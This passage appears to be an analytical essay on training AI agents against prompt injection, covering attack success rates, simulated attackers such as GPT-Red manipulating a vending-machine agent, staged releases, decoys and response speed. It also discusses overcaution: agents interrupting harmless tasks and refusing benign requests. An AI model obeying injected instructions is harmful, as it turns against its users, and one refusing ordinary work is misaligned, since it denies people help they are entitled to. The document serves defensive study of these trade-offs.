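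A failure rate near zero can be a poor guide to how often real attackers will succeed. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model instead of planting text for it to read. But the model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. In a comparison in Anthropic's system card, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20% of cases.

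Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's largest gain over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, though the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Safeguards were switched on, so the result doesn't separate their effect from that of training.

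Robustness can differ greatly between an agent's tools. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that when the model used a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards. A developer would therefore need a separate cost estimate for each tool, and Mix B might not suit all of them.

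### The cost of too much suspicion

Training on many attacks can make an agent treat harmless pages as hostile. Suppose a certain phrase appears on every hostile page and on 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, and that 5% of the training pages are hostile. Among 100,000 training pages, 5,000 hostile pages and 95 harmless ones contain the phrase, so 98% of the pages containing it are hostile. If only 2 in 100,000 pages are hostile in real use, the phrase appears on those 2 and on about 100 harmless ones. An agent that stopped whenever it saw the phrase would then interrupt about 50 harmless tasks for each attack. If 40 in 100,000 pages were hostile, it would interrupt about 2.5 harmless tasks for each attack.

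Correct importance weights would prevent this mistake if they worked as intended. The developer can also reward the agent for completing the user's task. One reason to do this is that a false alarm usually does little harm if the agent ignores the suspicious text and finishes the task. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has the attacker rewrite some harmless requests to look dangerous, so a defender that refuses everything loses on those requests. *CoDeL* (2026) mixes tasks that contain planted instructions with clean ones.

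Ignoring instructions can do harm, because users often want an agent to follow directions in a document or form. Shi and colleagues found that following outside text with a warning not to reveal private information cut the success rate of the best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But they point out that the same warning could stop an agent from sharing information with someone the user trusts.

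Developers report that adversarial training itself causes little or no loss of usefulness. Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in Gemini's other abilities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard of users' preferences at its launch. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attacks did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, including in tests for needless refusals. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, handles unsafe requests better, and refuses fewer harmless ones. These companies have a commercial interest in reporting no loss, and a leaderboard of ordinary chats would be unlikely to reveal that an agent ignores legitimate instructions in a form.

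Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

The clearest figure for lost usefulness in a released product comes from Claude Fable 5, whose filters hand some requests to an older, weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. That leaves up to 5,000 affected sessions in every 100,000, close to the 4,000 needless refusals in the invented Mix C. Some of those switches were surely justified, and a weaker answer is less of a loss to the user than a refusal, but a cautious setting can still affect a noticeable share of ordinary use.

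### Attacks that nobody simulated

A simulated attacker can be stronger than real attackers in some respects and more limited in others. Because OpenAI's attacker for Atlas reads the agent's reasoning, it may find attacks that no real attacker would. GPT-Red can normally alter only one tool response or a small set of files, while a criminal could write an email, a web page and a calendar entry that work together.

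Wallace and colleagues tested whether attacks developed in a simulation work on a real system. GPT-Red practised on a simulated version of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. GPT-Red cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is good evidence that simulated practice can reveal real weaknesses, but it doesn't show that real attackers would target the same ones.

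The larger risk is that the simulation leaves out a whole kind of misuse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages and requests for forbidden content, and that humans may find kinds of attack that it did not. The misuse of Grok needed no cleverness, and the malicious OpenClaw skills worked partly by deceiving the user instead of the agent.

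If the training mix were based only on the agent's current weaknesses, it would leave out any attack that the agent resists in every test. A developer can reduce this risk by giving every known hazard a minimum share of the mix, however rare or well handled it seems. OpenAI retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which at least shows when an old weakness has returned. It also feeds attacks seen in real use into the Atlas loop, but this helps only after somebody has tried them.

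### What a staged release can measure

A developer can release an agent to a few users first and measure *f* before choosing a mix for everyone. Suppose a trial of 10,000 sessions contains two attacks. The estimate is then 20 attacks per 100,000 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 72. This is very imprecise, but Mix B is best anywhere between 3.3 and 150, which covers nearly all of the interval. Attacks would have to rise to more than 7.5 times the estimated rate before Mix C became better than Mix B.

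The developer can't tell from the trial whether attackers will react. Releasing the agent in several stages provides more information. If *f* is 20 with 1% of users, 25 with 10% and 30 with half of them, attackers seem to be reacting weakly. If *f* rises from 20 to 60 to 180 over the same stages, the developer should switch to C before opening the agent to everyone. Each stage has to last long enough for attackers to respond, which may take days for opportunistic misusers and months for people who plant text on web pages. The results may also mislead if early users are unusually careful or if attackers wait for the full release.

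Companies already release some agents in stages, mainly to limit harm and improve safeguards. Anthropic first offered its Claude browser extension as a research preview, then tested the original and improved versions against the same adaptive attacker before a wider launch. The attack success rate was about 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The comparison did not measure how often users met attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in phases that depended on how far it trusted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Such a release protects the public, but trusted users are a poor sample for measuring misuse.

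A developer could measure the reaction more directly with decoys, which are web pages, mailboxes and agent accounts that no real person uses. It would set them up well before the launch and count the instructions that outsiders place in them before and after. If hostile emails to decoy mailboxes rose from 5 a week to 50 after the launch, while similar mailboxes with no visible link to the agent stayed at 5, the release would be a likely cause. The developer could use the tenfold increase to adjust an encounter frequency if real mailboxes attracted attackers in the same way.

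Decoys could also help estimate the reaction function. Half of the decoy agents could appear to obey harmless test instructions while the other half ignored them, and the developer could count how many attackers returned to each group. The difference would show how strongly success attracts attacks, which the developer can't learn from a single measurement of *f*. But skilled attackers may recognise the decoys, and an agent that seems to obey might encourage people to attack real users.

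After a full launch, a popular agent produces data quickly. At a million sessions a day, a rise in *f* from 20 to 150 would increase attacks from 200 a day to 1,500, and a working detector would reveal the change within a day. The developer would then have to work out how fast it could respond.

### How fast a developer can respond

OpenAI took two months to announce a retrained model for Atlas, while requests for sexualised images from Grok peaked after four days and attackers filled OpenClaw's store within about a week. Retraining that takes two months would come too late for a surge like either of these. It could keep up with text planted on public pages, which would take years to increase twentyfold at the growth rates in the web scans.

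Filters and product settings can change much sooner. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 within 48 hours when users objected. Removing a restriction is easier than building a new one, but a developer that prepares a filter or an extra confirmation step in advance could probably turn it on about as fast.

The developer could also prepare a second mix. Suppose the agent has a million sessions a day, *f* is normally 20, and an outbreak would raise it to 400 from the first day. During an outbreak, Mix B costs 50,000 units a day more than Mix C. If training a replacement takes 60 days, the extra cost reaches 3 million units. If the developer has already trained and tested a Mix C version and can switch to it in two days, the extra cost is 100,000 units.

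The developer can be less cautious at launch if it can replace the model quickly. Without an outbreak, launching with C is worse than launching with B by 26,000 units a day, or about 1.6 million over 60 days. C is the better first choice only if the chance of an outbreak is above 34% when a replacement takes 60 days, or above 94% when it takes two days. Preparing a response can therefore be worth more than a better forecast, as long as training the second version costs less than the outbreak would.

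Switching back to B needs more care, because if attacks fall after the switch to C, the attackers may have lost interest in the agent or may be waiting for weaker defences. The developer can return a small, random share of users to B and compare misuse between the groups. This works for abusive requests but not for text planted in web pages, because both groups read the same pages. For planted text, the developer would have to rely on decoys or keep C until the hostile pages begin to disappear.
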